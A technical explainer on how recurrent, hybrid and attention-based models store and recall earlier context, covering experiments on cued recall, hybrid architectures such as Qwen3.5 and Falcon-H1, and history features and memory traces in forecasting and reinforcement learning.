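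Of the 15 pretrained models tested, only versions of RWKV-7, a recurrent model with a matrix state in each layer, responded reliably to the cue. In the largest version, with 13.3 billion parameters, an exact name as the cue raised accuracy by as much as 52 points on lists of 128 biographies. With 16 biographies, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet gained at most a few points, although they answered only 5 to 10 percent of questions correctly without the cue.

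RWKV-7's gain depended on matching text. Quoting an exact value from the person's biography, such as their home city, raised recall by up to 30 points. Giving their initials or birth decade didn't help, and neither did naming the kind of detail the question would ask for. A sentence telling the model to ignore the person still raised recall by 35 points, compared with 46 for a sentence telling it to remember them.

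Park and Yang then fine-tuned the models on 12,000 lists with truthful cues. On lists of 256 biographies, or about 20,000 tokens, RWKV-7's accuracy with an exact name as the cue rose from 8 to 97 percent. Its accuracy without a cue also rose, from 13 to 84 percent on lists of 64 biographies. Gated DeltaNet improved mostly when it had a cue, reaching 84 to 93 percent on lists of up to 256 biographies, compared with only 12 to 17 percent without one.

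Most of this improvement still came from matching. After fine-tuning, the instruction to ignore a person raised recall of that person by 58 points in Gated DeltaNet, 42 in DeltaNet and 9 in RWKV-7. RWKV-7 began to respond to initials and birth decades, but no model learned to use a cue about the kind of detail, even though such cues made up a sixth of the training examples. Park and Yang measured only the answers, so fine-tuning may not have changed what the models stored.

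An experiment with small models gives better evidence about storage. Park and Yang trained a four-layer RWKV-7 from scratch on lists of random key-value pairs, with a state of 16,384 numbers. With 1,024 pairs, it returned 95 percent of the values whose keys it had seen before the list and 7.5 percent of the others. A Transformer returned all of them. Seeing the keys first mattered most when the state was small. With 128 pairs, accuracy was 77 percentage points higher for those keys with a state of 8,192 numbers, 28 points higher with 16,384 and almost the same with 65,536.

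To find where the model kept the cue, Park and Yang copied the first layer's state, before the list began, from a run with the cue into a run without it. This restored recall, but copying the other layers' states did not. The first layer therefore holds the key from the cue, and the layers above use it to control what they store.

Park and Yang suggest that language models rarely learn this from ordinary text because a passage seldom indicates what a later question will be. Later references usually repeat the exact name, which fits the matching they observed. They also cite earlier research in which repeating the whole prompt improved recurrent models' recall, since the state already contains the question by the second reading.

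### When compression helps

A limited memory can also lead a model to learn more about its data. Park and Yang showed this with handwritten digits, drawn in 28 by 28 black or white pixels. The model received between a quarter and all of an image's pixels in random order, each as a position and a colour, and then had to give the colour at certain positions. During training, it was asked only about pixels it had received, so copying was a perfect strategy and the model was not rewarded for guessing the rest.

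Afterwards, they tested the models on the missing pixels. Because most pixels are background, they averaged the accuracy on ink pixels and the accuracy on background pixels, so always answering "background" scores 0.50. They also tested the models on handwritten letters, which had not appeared in training.

| Model | Memory | Listed pixels | Missing pixels, digits | Missing pixels, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
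| RWKV-7 | 9,216 numbers | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Transformer | up to 3.2 million numbers | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

RWKV-7 completed the digits, while the Transformer had only learned to copy. If Lindqvist and Orvieto's ratio applied here, RWKV-7's state would hold about 290 separate associations, and most of the lists contain more pixels than that. A description of the digit's shape takes less space and predicts pixels that aren't in the list. When Park and Yang supplied the pixels of a different digit with a similar amount of ink, the score fell to 0.64, so the model was using the particular image and not just an average digit. The result for letters is weaker evidence, because predicting the pixels that are most often black in the digits scored 0.74.

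The benefit of a small state depends on how much the model has to compress. In another experiment, the model read 192 temperature-like readings from a 24 by 24 grid on which the warm area formed a letter. A cue before the list indicated roughly which reading the question would be about. With a vague cue and a state of only 256 numbers, RWKV-7 predicted the unseen cells with an error of 0.59, compared with 0.65 for interpolating between the nearest readings. States of more than 512 numbers did worse than interpolation. With a precise cue, the error with the small state was 1.65, because the model could answer the training questions by storing only the readings near the cue.

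Limiting memory also helped Transformers. On the same grid, a Transformer that could keep only 288 of the 576 tokens in the list had an error of 0.73, compared with 1.63 for full attention. So the advantage comes from the limited memory and doesn't require a recurrent state.

Park and Yang confirmed this with ordinary sliding windows. They built sequences of key-value pairs in which three hidden numbers, different in each sequence, determined every value. Transformers trained with windows of 36 to 60 tokens predicted the values of missing keys better than Transformers that saw the whole sequence, in all five pairs of runs at every window size. The median gain ranged from 17 to 29 points. Imposing a window only after training made the predictions worse. No model could predict the missing values when they were random.

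These models were small and the tasks artificial, and Park and Yang don't report a gain on any practical task. The advantage also depends on the form of the input. When they fine-tuned the digit models to classify digits using 16 labelled examples of each, RWKV-7 scored about 0.5 and the Transformer 0.17. A conventional image model that had learned to fill in hidden pixels from the two-dimensional picture scored 0.79.

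## Models that combine attention with a recurrent state

A hybrid model combines attention, which can recall tokens exactly, with a recurrent state of fixed size. Its access to old tokens depends mainly on whether its attention layers can read the whole context or only a short window.

### Alternating layers and parallel blocks

In the simplest layout, each layer is either a recurrent layer or an attention layer. Qwen3.5, an open model family that Alibaba released in February 2026, repeats a group of three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and one full-attention layer. According to its model card, the 4-billion-parameter version has eight of these groups, or 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers.

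Falcon-H1, another open family, has both mechanisms in every layer. As *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes it, each layer passes its input to an attention branch and to a recurrent branch of the Mamba-2 type, then adds the results:

output = recurrent(input) + attention(input)

Every Falcon-H1 layer therefore needs an attention cache, while only a quarter of Qwen3.5's layers do. With the dimensions on the model card and 2 bytes per number, one token in Qwen3.5-4B takes up

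2 (key and value) × 8 layers × 4 heads × 256 dimensions × 2 bytes = 32 KiB

of cache, which comes to 8 GiB for the full window of 262,144 tokens. It would be 32 GiB if all 32 layers used attention. The states of the 24 Gated DeltaNet layers add about 24 MiB in total, however long the input is.

### Full attention in every fourth layer

Some models use recurrence in place of most attention layers to save time and memory. They don't need it to reach old tokens, because their remaining attention layers can attend to the whole context. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement, the largest Qwen3.5 model generates text 3.5 times as fast as the older Qwen3-235B-A22B with 32,000 tokens of context and 7.2 times as fast with 256,000. The two models use a similar number of parameters per token, 17 and 22 billion. Other design changes contributed, but the advantage roughly doubles with the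 longer context, which suggests that the smaller attention cache matters a lot.

The savings need not reduce quality. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen team trained three 28-layer models on the same amount of text. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in every fourth layer, and filled the remaining layers with 128-token sliding windows in one model and Gated DeltaNet in the other. Average scores on nine benchmarks were 49.9 for full attention, 51.2 with sliding windows and 53.8 with Gated DeltaNet. The Gated DeltaNet model beat full attention on every benchmark except one coding test.

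The Qwen team cautions that this comparison doesn't isolate the cause of each improvement. The benchmarks also have short inputs, so they show little about how the models handle distant tokens. The team considers the full-attention layers particularly important for long inputs.

A recurrent layer reads tokens in order, so the vectors it passes to an attention layer already contain some information about position. Removing the position encoding from the attention layers made little difference in pretraining, but after further training the model without it was much more likely to keep writing without stopping, so the team kept the encoding.

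Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that came out of this work, also switches its full-attention layers to a sparse version late in training. The sparse version averages the keys of neighbouring tokens into one key per block, scores the blocks and attends only to tokens in the highest-scoring ones. With a million tokens of context, this made the attention computation 7.6 times as fast when reading a prompt and 4.9 times as fast when generating text. Any earlier token can still be selected, so the cache continues to grow.

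### Short windows with recurrence behind them

If all the attention layers have short windows, the attention cache stops growing too. Stacked layers can carry information a little way beyond the window, but only the recurrent state can carry it from much older tokens. The hybrid version of *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) works this way, with a sliding-window layer after each recurrent layer.

*Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* (ICLR 2026) tested how window length affects a model that combines attention with a recurrent state. The model, SWAX, alternates sliding-window attention layers with layers from xLSTM, a family of recurrent networks whose state is a matrix. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained models of 1.4 billion parameters with windows of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They trained each model on 150 billion tokens, cut into segments of about 16,000.

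The model with the longest window did best on the usual measures, with the lowest perplexity (2.52, compared with 2.55 for the shortest window) and the highest average on tests with short inputs (40.9, compared with 39.8). Shorter windows gave better long-context recall. On the RULER tasks that require finding hidden items, the model with a 128-token window scored 16 points higher than the 2,048-token model, nearly twice its score. In inputs of 131,000 tokens, models with windows of up to 512 tokens still found a single hidden item about 30 percent of the time, while the 2,048-token model almost never did.

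The researchers think this happens because a long window leaves the recurrent layers too little to learn. Most of the earlier tokens that help a prediction lie within the last 2,048, and softmax attention retrieves them more precisely than a recurrent state can. Training therefore improves the attention layers and rarely teaches the recurrent layers to store anything. With a 128-token window, attention can't reach many of those tokens, so training can reduce the error only by improving the recurrent layers.

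If the hybrid with a long window has not learned to use its recurrent layers for recall, it should do about as well as a model without them. The researchers trained an attention-only model with 2,048-token windows in every layer, and its recall was very similar to the hybrid's. With 128-token windows, the two models performed quite differently.

Training with a short window and then lengthening it for use doesn't work, because recall collapses when the window exceeds its training length. The researchers instead varied the window during training. They randomly chose 128 or 2,048 tokens for each batch, except in the last 10 percent of training, when they always used 2,048. The finished model also used 2,048. The table gives the results for models of 7 billion parameters, with a 75 percent probability of the short window in the random choice.

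| Window during training | Finding hidden items (%) | Short-input tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (xLSTM layers only) | 37.2 | 48.2 |
| 128 | 34.8 | 48.8 |
| 2,048 | 29.5 | 49.3 |
| Varied, then 2,048 | 37.9 | 49.5 |

The varied window combined a short window's recall with a long window's scores on short inputs. But xLSTM without any attention found hidden items almost as well, so at this size the attention layers mainly helped with short inputs. The method is also sensitive to its settings. A probability of 50 percent had been enough for the smaller model, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 30.8 on hidden items with that setting.

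The evidence is mixed on more realistic tasks. The varied window gave the best results on all three additional long-context benchmarks with xLSTM recurrent layers, but with Gated DeltaNet layers the fixed 2,048-token window scored highest on two of them, LongBench and BABILong, even though it was much worse at finding hidden items. All LongBench and BABILong scores were below 12 percent, so these small models could do few of the tasks.

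### Adding recurrence to a finished Transformer

Training a hybrid from scratch takes a lot of compute, so engineers also convert existing Transformers. The LoLCATs method replaces full attention with a short window plus linear attention, then retrains the model on about 40 million tokens. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* compared such conversions with a much simpler change, which lets each token attend only to the first four tokens and the most recent ones, without retraining the model.

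Adding a poorly trained recurrent state to an attention window can make a model worse. A simple window usually outperformed LoLCATs, which combines a window with a recurrent state. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.8 percent with full attention, 49.2 percent with a 512-token window and 0.6 percent after conversion with LoLCATs. In one test of finding a hidden item in about 4,000 tokens, a 128-token window succeeded 12.6 percent of the time, while LoLCATs with a window of the same size never succeeded.

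William, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, got more out of the recurrent state and asked how many layers need one. They converted Llama 3.1 8B by giving each of its 32 layers a 512-token window and a small network *f* as its recurrent state. As the model reads, each layer adjusts its *f* to return the right value for each key, by taking a gradient step on

½ ‖f(k) − v‖²

If *f* is a single matrix, this step is the delta rule, with the step size in the role of β.

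The first experiment removed the recurrent state from one layer at a time and measured the effect on a recall test. Only the recurrent states in the first two and last four layers mattered much, while the sliding windows contributed at every depth. The second experiment removed the state from whole groups of layers and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The original Llama model had a perplexity of 7.4.

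| Layers with a recurrent state | Perplexity | Total state (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 10.2 | 201 |
| First 2 and last 4 | 10.0 | 38 |
| The 26 in between | 488 | 164 |

The six outer layers were enough, but the figure of 488 exaggerates their importance. Llama with the same short window and no recurrent state stayed within one point of full attention on six common-sense tests. The converted model had come to depend on input from the state during training, so removing it disrupted the rest of the network. The same doubt applies to *Hymba* (2024), an earlier parallel hybrid whose accuracy fell to the level of random guessing without the recurrent part of its first layer.

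William and colleagues also found that the states in different layers held closely related information in different coordinates. In the final model, one layer writes a state and several others read it, each through its own trained matrix. Two shared states, 12.6 MB in total, replace the original 32. The middle layers' states are still needed during training, which became unstable without them.

On three tests of finding facts in documents, this model averaged 41.6 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for the version with a state in every layer. The window alone scored 29.6 percent and full attention 75.6 percent. With Mistral 7B, adding two shared states to the window raised the score only from 33.3 to 35.5 percent.

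Recall improved greatly when William and colleagues put a full-attention layer after every three hybrid layers and trained the model on retrieval tasks. This version scored 98.3 percent on RULER with 4,000-token inputs, above the original model's 92.3. With 16,000 tokens, its score fell to 82.9, below the original's 85.7. The retrieval training included examples of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, so part of the advantage at those lengths may come from training on similar tasks.

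### Separating the two memories

Deleting a layer's recurrent part changes how the model processes every token, so the result reflects both the loss of stored information and damage to the network. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) used such deletions to test each component in each of the 36 layers of a small Falcon-H1. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) left the network intact and changed only what it carried over from earlier text.

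In the first method, split-prefill, the model reads a context, such as a small dictionary, and the software saves the attention cache and the recurrent states. The model then reads a question with both memories, only the cache, or only the recurrent states. All the layers process the question normally, so the three conditions differ only in what remains of the context.

Afendulev and colleagues used four simple tasks. Two tested exact recall, and the model had to return either the value for a key in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries or the item at a given position in a list of 4 to 10. In the other two, which tested behaviour, the context either told the model to answer only in a certain language or described a persona, such as a pirate, and an ordinary question in English followed. The table shows the percentage of successful answers for Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B with both the cache and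 the state, the cache only, and the state only, in that order.

| Task | Qwen: both | Cache | State | Falcon: both | Cache | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for a key | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| Item at a position | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Requested language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Persona | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

With only the cache, the models kept 64 to 98 percent of their full score on exact recall but almost never answered in the requested language. With only the recurrent states, they answered in that language 70 to 79 percent of the time but recalled nothing. The pattern held in both models, although one has an alternating layout and the other a parallel one.

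A software fault could also produce a recall score of zero. Afendulev and colleagues found that many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state when the question arrives as a single block of tokens, so they checked that restoring the state changed each model's output. The 70 percent score for language is further evidence that the state was reaching the models.

Lack of space can't explain the zeros either. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments, a single recurrent layer returned more than 3,000 stored pairs, and these lists had at most 10 items. A more likely cause, proposed for SWAX, is that training puts little pressure on the recurrent layers to learn exact recall if full attention handles it throughout.

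The recall result held in all nine hybrid models that Afendulev and colleagues tested. With only the recurrent states, no model scored above 2 percent on either recall task. The behavioural result was less consistent. In the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1, language-following reached 41 percent with only the states and 25 percent with only the cache, but the model did better on the persona task with the cache.

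### Access, not age

Afendulev and colleagues argue that attention and the recurrent state differ in how the model can use the information they hold, not in how old that information is. The attention cache contains the language instruction, for example. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B which language it should answer in and left it only the cache, it gave the correct language's English name, such as "French", 90 percent of the time. It gave the name in the language itself, such as "Français", only 5 percent of the time. With only the recurrent states, the figures were 10 and 95 percent.

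So the model could look up the instruction in the cache and still not act on it, but it could act on it through the recurrent state with no lookup. This probe used only 20 languages, and Falcon-H1-3B did not show the same reversal. The larger language test in the table gives stronger evidence. But none of the tests varied the distance to the information, so a recurrent state might also fade with age.

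The recurrent state keeps some trace of the items in a list. After reading "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and similar words, Qwen3.5-4B with only its recurrent states wrongly said 87 percent of the time that "sleep" had been in the list, compared with 10 percent for unrelated words. With only the cache, it never made this mistake. Falcon-H1-3B behaved similarly, wrongly accepting 45 percent of related words and almost no unrelated ones. Falcon-H1-7B was a poor test because it often accepted absent words even with only the cache.

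Another test checked whether models accept a new word made from parts of listed words. After a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", Qwen3.5-4B with only its states accepted "sunlight" 32 percent of the time, compared with 18 and 5 percent when the list contained only one of the two parts. This effect was weaker and disappeared in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which accepted such words about half the time in all three cases. Together, the tests suggest that the state holds the general meaning of a list better than its exact members.

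### Swapping instead of deleting

In training, the cache and the recurrent states always develop together. A model might therefore fail under split-prefill because the combination is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing, much as an unfamiliar combination led to the perplexity of 488 in ANCHOR.

The second method, state-swap, avoids an empty memory by combining memories from two complete, ordinary contexts in the same format. The model reads the contexts separately, each with its own dictionary and language instruction. The software then combines the attention cache from context A with the recurrent states from context B, and the model answers a question about a key that has different values in the two dictionaries. If deletion had only broken the model, there would be no reason for the value to come from one context and the language from the other.

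In Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B, at least 99 percent of the answers gave the value from A in the language of B, and the reverse combination worked equally well. Falcon-H1-7B did this 87 to 89 percent of the time. In the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1, the value always came from the cache, but the language followed the recurrent states only 71 to 72 percent of the time. The larger Falcon models seem to take some of their instructions from the cache.

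State-swap is still artificial, since no real text produces two memories that disagree. It shows which memory the model relies on when they conflict, but not everything each one contains, and Afendulev and colleagues limit their claim accordingly. All the main models they tested had attention over the whole context. In SWAX, where attention could reach only the most recent tokens, the recurrent layers learned to recall specific items, so the sharp split in Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 probably results from how they were trained rather than from a fixed limit of recurrent states.

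## History features: summaries of the past computed outside the model

A program computes each history feature from the past by a fixed rule and supplies it to the model as an ordinary input. A person decides what these features keep from the past, whereas in a recurrent or hybrid model, training determines what the state keeps. In the demand example, the program can look up the reading from 52 weeks ago and give it to the forecaster, whose window stays at 512 readings.

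### The main types

| Type | Example | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Lag feature | Demand at the same hour 52 weeks ago | One exact reading |
| Rolling mean | Average demand over the last 28 days | A recent level |
| Count or rate | Orders a customer placed in the last 90 days | How often something happens |
| Time since an event | Days since a machine's last repair | The date of one kind of event |
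| Memory trace | 0.99 × old trace + 0.01 × newest reading | A level that gives recent readings more weight |

*Survey and Taxonomy* (2024), a review of Transformer forecasters by Xu, Wu and colleagues, describes lags and rolling statistics, including medians and maxima as well as means. The choice of statistic matters. If one hour in 28 days had ten times the usual demand, the mean would rise by only 1.3 percent, while the maximum would be ten times as high.

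These features need little memory. Ten years of hourly readings take up about 350 KB at 4 bytes each, which is less than three tokens take up in the attention cache of Llama 3.1 8B. For a 28-day rolling mean, the program must store the last 28 days of readings so that it can drop the oldest one each hour, while for a memory trace it needs to store only the trace's previous value.

The main drawback of history features is that someone has to know in advance what will matter. Levels, rates and yearly repeats are easy to anticipate. A hospital can also add a yes-or-no feature that records a penicillin allergy indefinitely. But few designers would think to add one for an instruction never to email a particular client.

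### Where the features enter the model

The program can add features to every token by computing them as they stood at that token's hour and appending them to the reading. A trained matrix then turns each combined list into a vector. Five features on 512 tokens add 2,560 input numbers but no extra attention scores. Every layer can use the features, so attention could give more weight to hours when demand differed sharply from the year before.

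Features can also go in as extra tokens at the start of the window. This suits values that stay the same throughout the window, such as a customer's order rate before it began. One extra token raises the number of attention scores per head from 262,144 to 263,169, and the causal mask lets every later token attend to it.

Older readings can go in the same place without being summarized. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026) tried this with two pretrained forecasters, Moirai 2 and Timer-XL, in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* They gave each model the latest 24 readings, preceded by a stretch of readings that ended two weeks earlier. On most of their four datasets of traffic, energy and climate readings, lengthening this older stretch changed the error in much the same way as lengthening an ordinary window. Because of the gap, the older readings are unlikely to have helped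 by leading directly into the forecast. More likely, they helped the model identify the kind of series it was forecasting.

A small simulation supports this explanation. Butera and colleagues generated 1,000 series in which each value depended only on the previous two. The rule differed from series to series. A network trained on a single series came close to the lowest possible error with a window of two readings. One network trained on all the series needed a much longer window, because two readings aren't enough to identify a series' rule. When this network also received 46 older readings from the same series, a window of two was nearly enough.

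Finally, the Transformer can process the window alone, and a small network can then combine the Transformer's last output vector with the features. If a feature changes, only the small network has to run again. But the features can't influence what attention selects. For example, the number of days since a repair couldn't direct attention to the vibration readings that followed the repair.

A trained network can also produce the summary. Butera and colleagues used one network to turn 720 older readings into a vector, which a forecaster added or concatenated to its own vectors. The software can save and reuse this vector, so a hundred forecasts from 24 recent readings each require 720 + 100 × 24 = 3,120 readings of input, compared with 100 × 744 = 74,400 if the forecaster reads all 744 each time.

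### When two numbers are enough

Some summaries lose nothing that matters for the prediction. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads. The probability of a particular sequence of *n* flips with *h* heads is

θ^h × (1 − θ)^(n−h)

The order of the flips doesn't appear in this formula, so any two sequences with the same *h* and *n* support the same conclusions about θ. Statisticians call the pair (*h*, *n*) a sufficient statistic because, once it is known, the rest of the data gives no further information about θ.

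A predictor can use the number of heads h and the number of flips n to forecast the next flip. Laplace's rule gives the probability of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2), which *Predictive Hypothesis Identification* (2008) derives by assuming that all possible biases of the coin are equally likely at the start. After 620 heads in 1,000 flips, the rule gives 621/1,002, or about 0.62.

The forecast still isn't perfect, because *n* flips only reveal θ approximately. Orlitsky and Suresh (2015), in *Competitive Distribution Estimation*, cite a 2004 result by Braess and Sauer on how small the loss can be. For *k* possible outcomes and a large number *n* of observations, the best method has a worst-case average KL divergence of about

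(k − 1)/(2n)

in nats. For a coin, *k* = 2, so the loss is 1/(2*n*). A predictor that sees 20 flips loses about 1/(2 × 20) = 0.025 nats per prediction. If it also receives the number of heads and the total over 1,000 flips, the loss falls to about 0.0005 nats. A window of 1,000 flips would achieve the same, but would need 2,500 times as many attention scores as a window of 20.

This matches the earlier estimate of 0.72/ℓ bits for a constant level with normally distributed readings, since half a nat is about 0.72 bits.

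### When the coin changes

The formula assumes that θ is the same at every flip. If θ instead rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.8 over the 1,000 flips, the full count gives an estimate of about 0.6, while the true value for the next flip is 0.8. The KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.092 nats. The table compares this with the divergence from counting only the most recent flips.

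| Flips counted | Loss if the coin is constant (nats) | Loss if the coin drifts (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Last 100 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| All 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.092 |

For the drifting coin, the full count is nearly four times worse than the last 20 flips alone. The full count estimates the average of the past 1,000 flips very precisely, but the next flip depends on the coin's current bias. The pair (*h*, *n*) is no longer sufficient, because it doesn't record which flips were recent.

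A memory trace handles this with a single number. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, it is about as noisy as an average of 99 flips, and the average age of the flips in it is 49. Its loss on the drifting coin is therefore also about 0.006 nats. The factor should be smaller when the drift is faster, so the designer needs some idea of how quickly the data change. Supplying several traces with different factors leaves part of that choice to the model.

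### Summaries of a hidden condition

Sufficient statistics also exist for hidden conditions, such as wear in a machine. Suppose a worn machine triggers a vibration alarm in 30 percent of hours and a healthy one in 10 percent. Each alarm multiplies the odds that the machine is worn by 3, and each quiet hour multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. In natural logarithms, the program adds 1.10 for an alarm and subtracts 0.25 for a quiet hour. If the odds start even, ten hours with four alarms bring the total to 2.89, a 95 percent probability of wear.

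If the condition never changes, this running total is all the program needs to keep. In general, the sufficient statistic is the belief vector, which lists the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves that running totals like this one can reproduce the belief vector exactly if the hidden state always moves to its next value in a fixed, predictable way.

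Random changes, such as a sudden fault, make the exact update more complicated. Zhao and colleagues propose a filter that keeps a share 1 − δ of the old totals and adds δ times the new evidence. With δ = 0 the filter would never respond to a change, and with δ = 1 it would use only the latest observation. If random changes are rare, with probability of order ε, the filter picks the wrong state at a rate of order ε × log(1/ε), which matches the best possible filter. It requires the probability of each observation in each state, such as the 30 and 10 percent in the example.

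### How Lag-Llama builds its tokens

Lag-Llama is a forecasting model that puts lag features into every token. Rasul, Ashok and colleagues (2023), in *Lag-Llama*, trained it on about 8,000 series from fields such as energy, transport and air quality. The designer first fixes a list of lags ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, the longest of which is *L*. The token for time *t* is then

token(t) = [x(t − ℓ₁), x(t − ℓ₂), …, calendar features of t, window mean, window variance]

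where x(t − ℓ₁) is the reading ℓ₁ steps before *t*. The calendar features range from the second of the minute to the quarter of the year. They also indicate how often the series was recorded, because in hourly data, for example, the hour changes from one token to the next while the minute stays the same.

A trained matrix turns each list into a vector, and a Transformer with a causal mask processes *C* of these vectors. It outputs three numbers that describe a probability distribution for the next reading: its centre, its width and how likely extreme values are. To forecast further ahead, the software draws a value from this distribution, treats it as a real reading and builds the next token from it.

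Suppose the lags are 1, 24, 168 and 8,736 hours and the window has 32 tokens. The newest token carries the last reading and the readings for the same hour yesterday, last week and 52 weeks ago. The token before it carries the same four readings shifted back by an hour. Together, the 32 tokens span *C* + *L* = 32 + 8,736 = 8,768 hours but contain only 119 different readings. Attention computes 32 × 32 = 1,024 scores per head, while a window with one token for each of those hours would need about 77 million.

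Lag-Llama uses a window of 32 tokens. Rasul and colleagues tried lengths from 32 to 1,024 in a random search of 100 configurations, and the best one had the shortest window. This fits the idea that lags can replace a long window, but the search also varied several other settings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of window length.

Lag-Llama is small, with about 2.4 million parameters. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (Achour, Bouher and colleagues, 2025) lists between 46 million and 500 million for the versions of Chronos and TimesFM tested there. After further training on each of seven new datasets, Lag-Llama had the best average rank, 2.8, ahead of 13 other forecasting methods. Without that training, its average rank was 6.7. These results reflect the whole design, so they don't show how much the lags contributed.

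Rasul and colleagues acknowledge that lags still require data reaching back at least *L* steps. A household that moved in three months ago has no reading from last year, so the program has to fill the gap, for example with a zero or an average for similar homes. Lags also don't shorten the sequence, as *TFMAdapter* (2025) points out. TimesFM, by contrast, combines 32 consecutive readings into one token, so 32 tokens cover 1,024 hours.

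The designer must also choose the right lags. A lag of 8,736 hours, or 364 days, falls on the same weekday last year, but the date is a day or two off. A lag of 8,760 hours, or 365 days, usually falls on the same date but a different weekday. Neither lag accounts for Easter, whose date can shift by several weeks from one year to the next. An attention layer with a two-year window could learn to find last year's Easter, while a lag feature always copies the reading from a fixed number of hours back.

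### Memory traces

Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, studied how much of the past a trace can hold. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring rewards. When each observation shows only part of the situation, the agent also needs to remember earlier ones. At every step, the trace *z* changes according to

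z ← λz + (1 − λ)y

where *y* is the new observation and λ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. If there are five possible observations, *y* is a list of five numbers with a 1 for the one that occurred and 0 for the others, so the trace also has five numbers. An observation made *k* steps ago has a weight of (1 − λ)λ^k. With λ = 0.9, the newest observation has a weight of 0.1, one from 10 steps ago has 0.035, and one from 50 steps ago has 0.0005.

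#### A trace can encode the whole history

Eberhard and colleagues prove that two different finite histories never produce the same trace if λ is rational and the observations are encoded as above. In principle, the five numbers in the trace are therefore enough to reconstruct the whole history.

For example, suppose λ = 0.1 and one entry in the list records alarms. If there have been only four steps, and from newest to oldest they were alarm, no alarm, alarm, alarm, then that entry of the trace is 0.9 × 1.011. The digits of 1.011 give the history in the same order, with 1 for an alarm and 0 for no alarm.

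In the proof, for each kind of observation, the difference between two traces divided by 1 − λ is a polynomial in λ whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. By the rational root theorem, any fraction that makes such a polynomial zero must be a whole number. Since λ is a fraction between 0 and 1, it can't make the polynomial zero, so the two traces can never be equal.

The conditions are necessary. If λ is about 0.618, the golden ratio minus one, then λ + λ² = 1, so an A preceded by two Bs gives the same trace as a B preceded by two As. With λ = 1/2, different infinite histories can also give the same trace, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1.

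The theorem also assumes that the computer stores the trace exactly. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, so with λ = 0.1 it could preserve only about seven steps.

#### Old observations become hard to tell apart

Even with exact numbers, the model has to read the trace, which is difficult if two different histories give almost identical ones. Suppose two histories share their last *m* observations and differ in older ones. Everything older than *m* steps has a total weight of λ^m, and the distance between two different observations is √2, so the distance between the two traces is at most

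√2 × λ^m

With λ = 0.9 and *m* = 50, this is about 0.007. To return +1 for one history and −1 for the other, a model would need a slope of about 270, since its output must change by 2 when its input changes by 0.007. Neural networks learn gradual functions more easily than steep ones, so a trace is useful mainly when the required slope is small.

A larger λ can reduce the slope. An observation from 49 steps ago has a weight of 0.0006 with λ = 0.9 and 0.0074, 13 times as much, with λ = 0.98. The weight of an observation from *k* − 1 steps ago is greatest when λ = (k − 1)/k.

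#### Traces compared with windows

Eberhard and colleagues compared two ways of predicting future rewards. One can use any function of the last *m* observations, and the other can use any function of the trace, as long as the function's slope stays below a limit. They measured the complexity of each set of functions, which indicates how much data an agent might need to find a good one.

For λ below 1/2, windows and traces are equivalent. For any window, some trace method predicts at least as well with the same complexity, up to a constant factor. Some window also comes arbitrarily close to the accuracy of any given trace method, with similar complexity. This is because the newest observation has weight 1 − λ, more than the combined weight λ of all the older ones, so the traces fall into separate groups that each correspond to one recent window.

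When λ is 1/2 or more, the groups can overlap, so different recent windows are no longer guaranteed to give clearly different traces. But for some problems, traces are then much more efficient than windows. Eberhard and colleagues prove this with the T-maze, in which an agent walks down a corridor of length *k*. A signal at the start, A or B, determines which way it should turn at the end, and the tiles in between all look the same. As with the valve setting, the agent must remember a single bit.

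A window must be at least *k* steps long to include the signal. There are five kinds of observation, so there are 5^k possible windows of that length, and the complexity of the window method grows at the same rate. With λ = (k − 1)/k, the complexity of the trace method grows no faster than k⁴. For a corridor of length 50, 5^50 is about 10³⁵ and 50⁴ is about 6 million, ignoring constant factors.

This comparison favours traces in that it allows every possible function of the window, however erratic, but only functions of the trace with a limited slope. A neural network that reads a window doesn't treat 10³⁵ cases separately, so the practical gap should be smaller than the theoretical one.

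In experiments with long corridors, agents with traces still succeeded more often than agents with windows. Eberhard and colleagues trained both kinds in a version of the T-maze with coloured tiles, using a standard reinforcement learning method and 50 random seeds per experiment. Some agents received a window as long as the corridor, and others received the current observation and one trace with λ = (k − 1)/k. The input to the agents with windows grew with the corridor, which made learning difficult.

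In another test, an agent moved at random along a line of 1,001 positions and had to predict its future rewards. It could observe only which of 11 sections it was in, and half of the observations were random. Traces again did much better than windows. A simple model of the trace needed 11 parameters, while a table of every possible window of length *m* needed 11^m. A smaller window method with 11*m* parameters also did no better than the traces.

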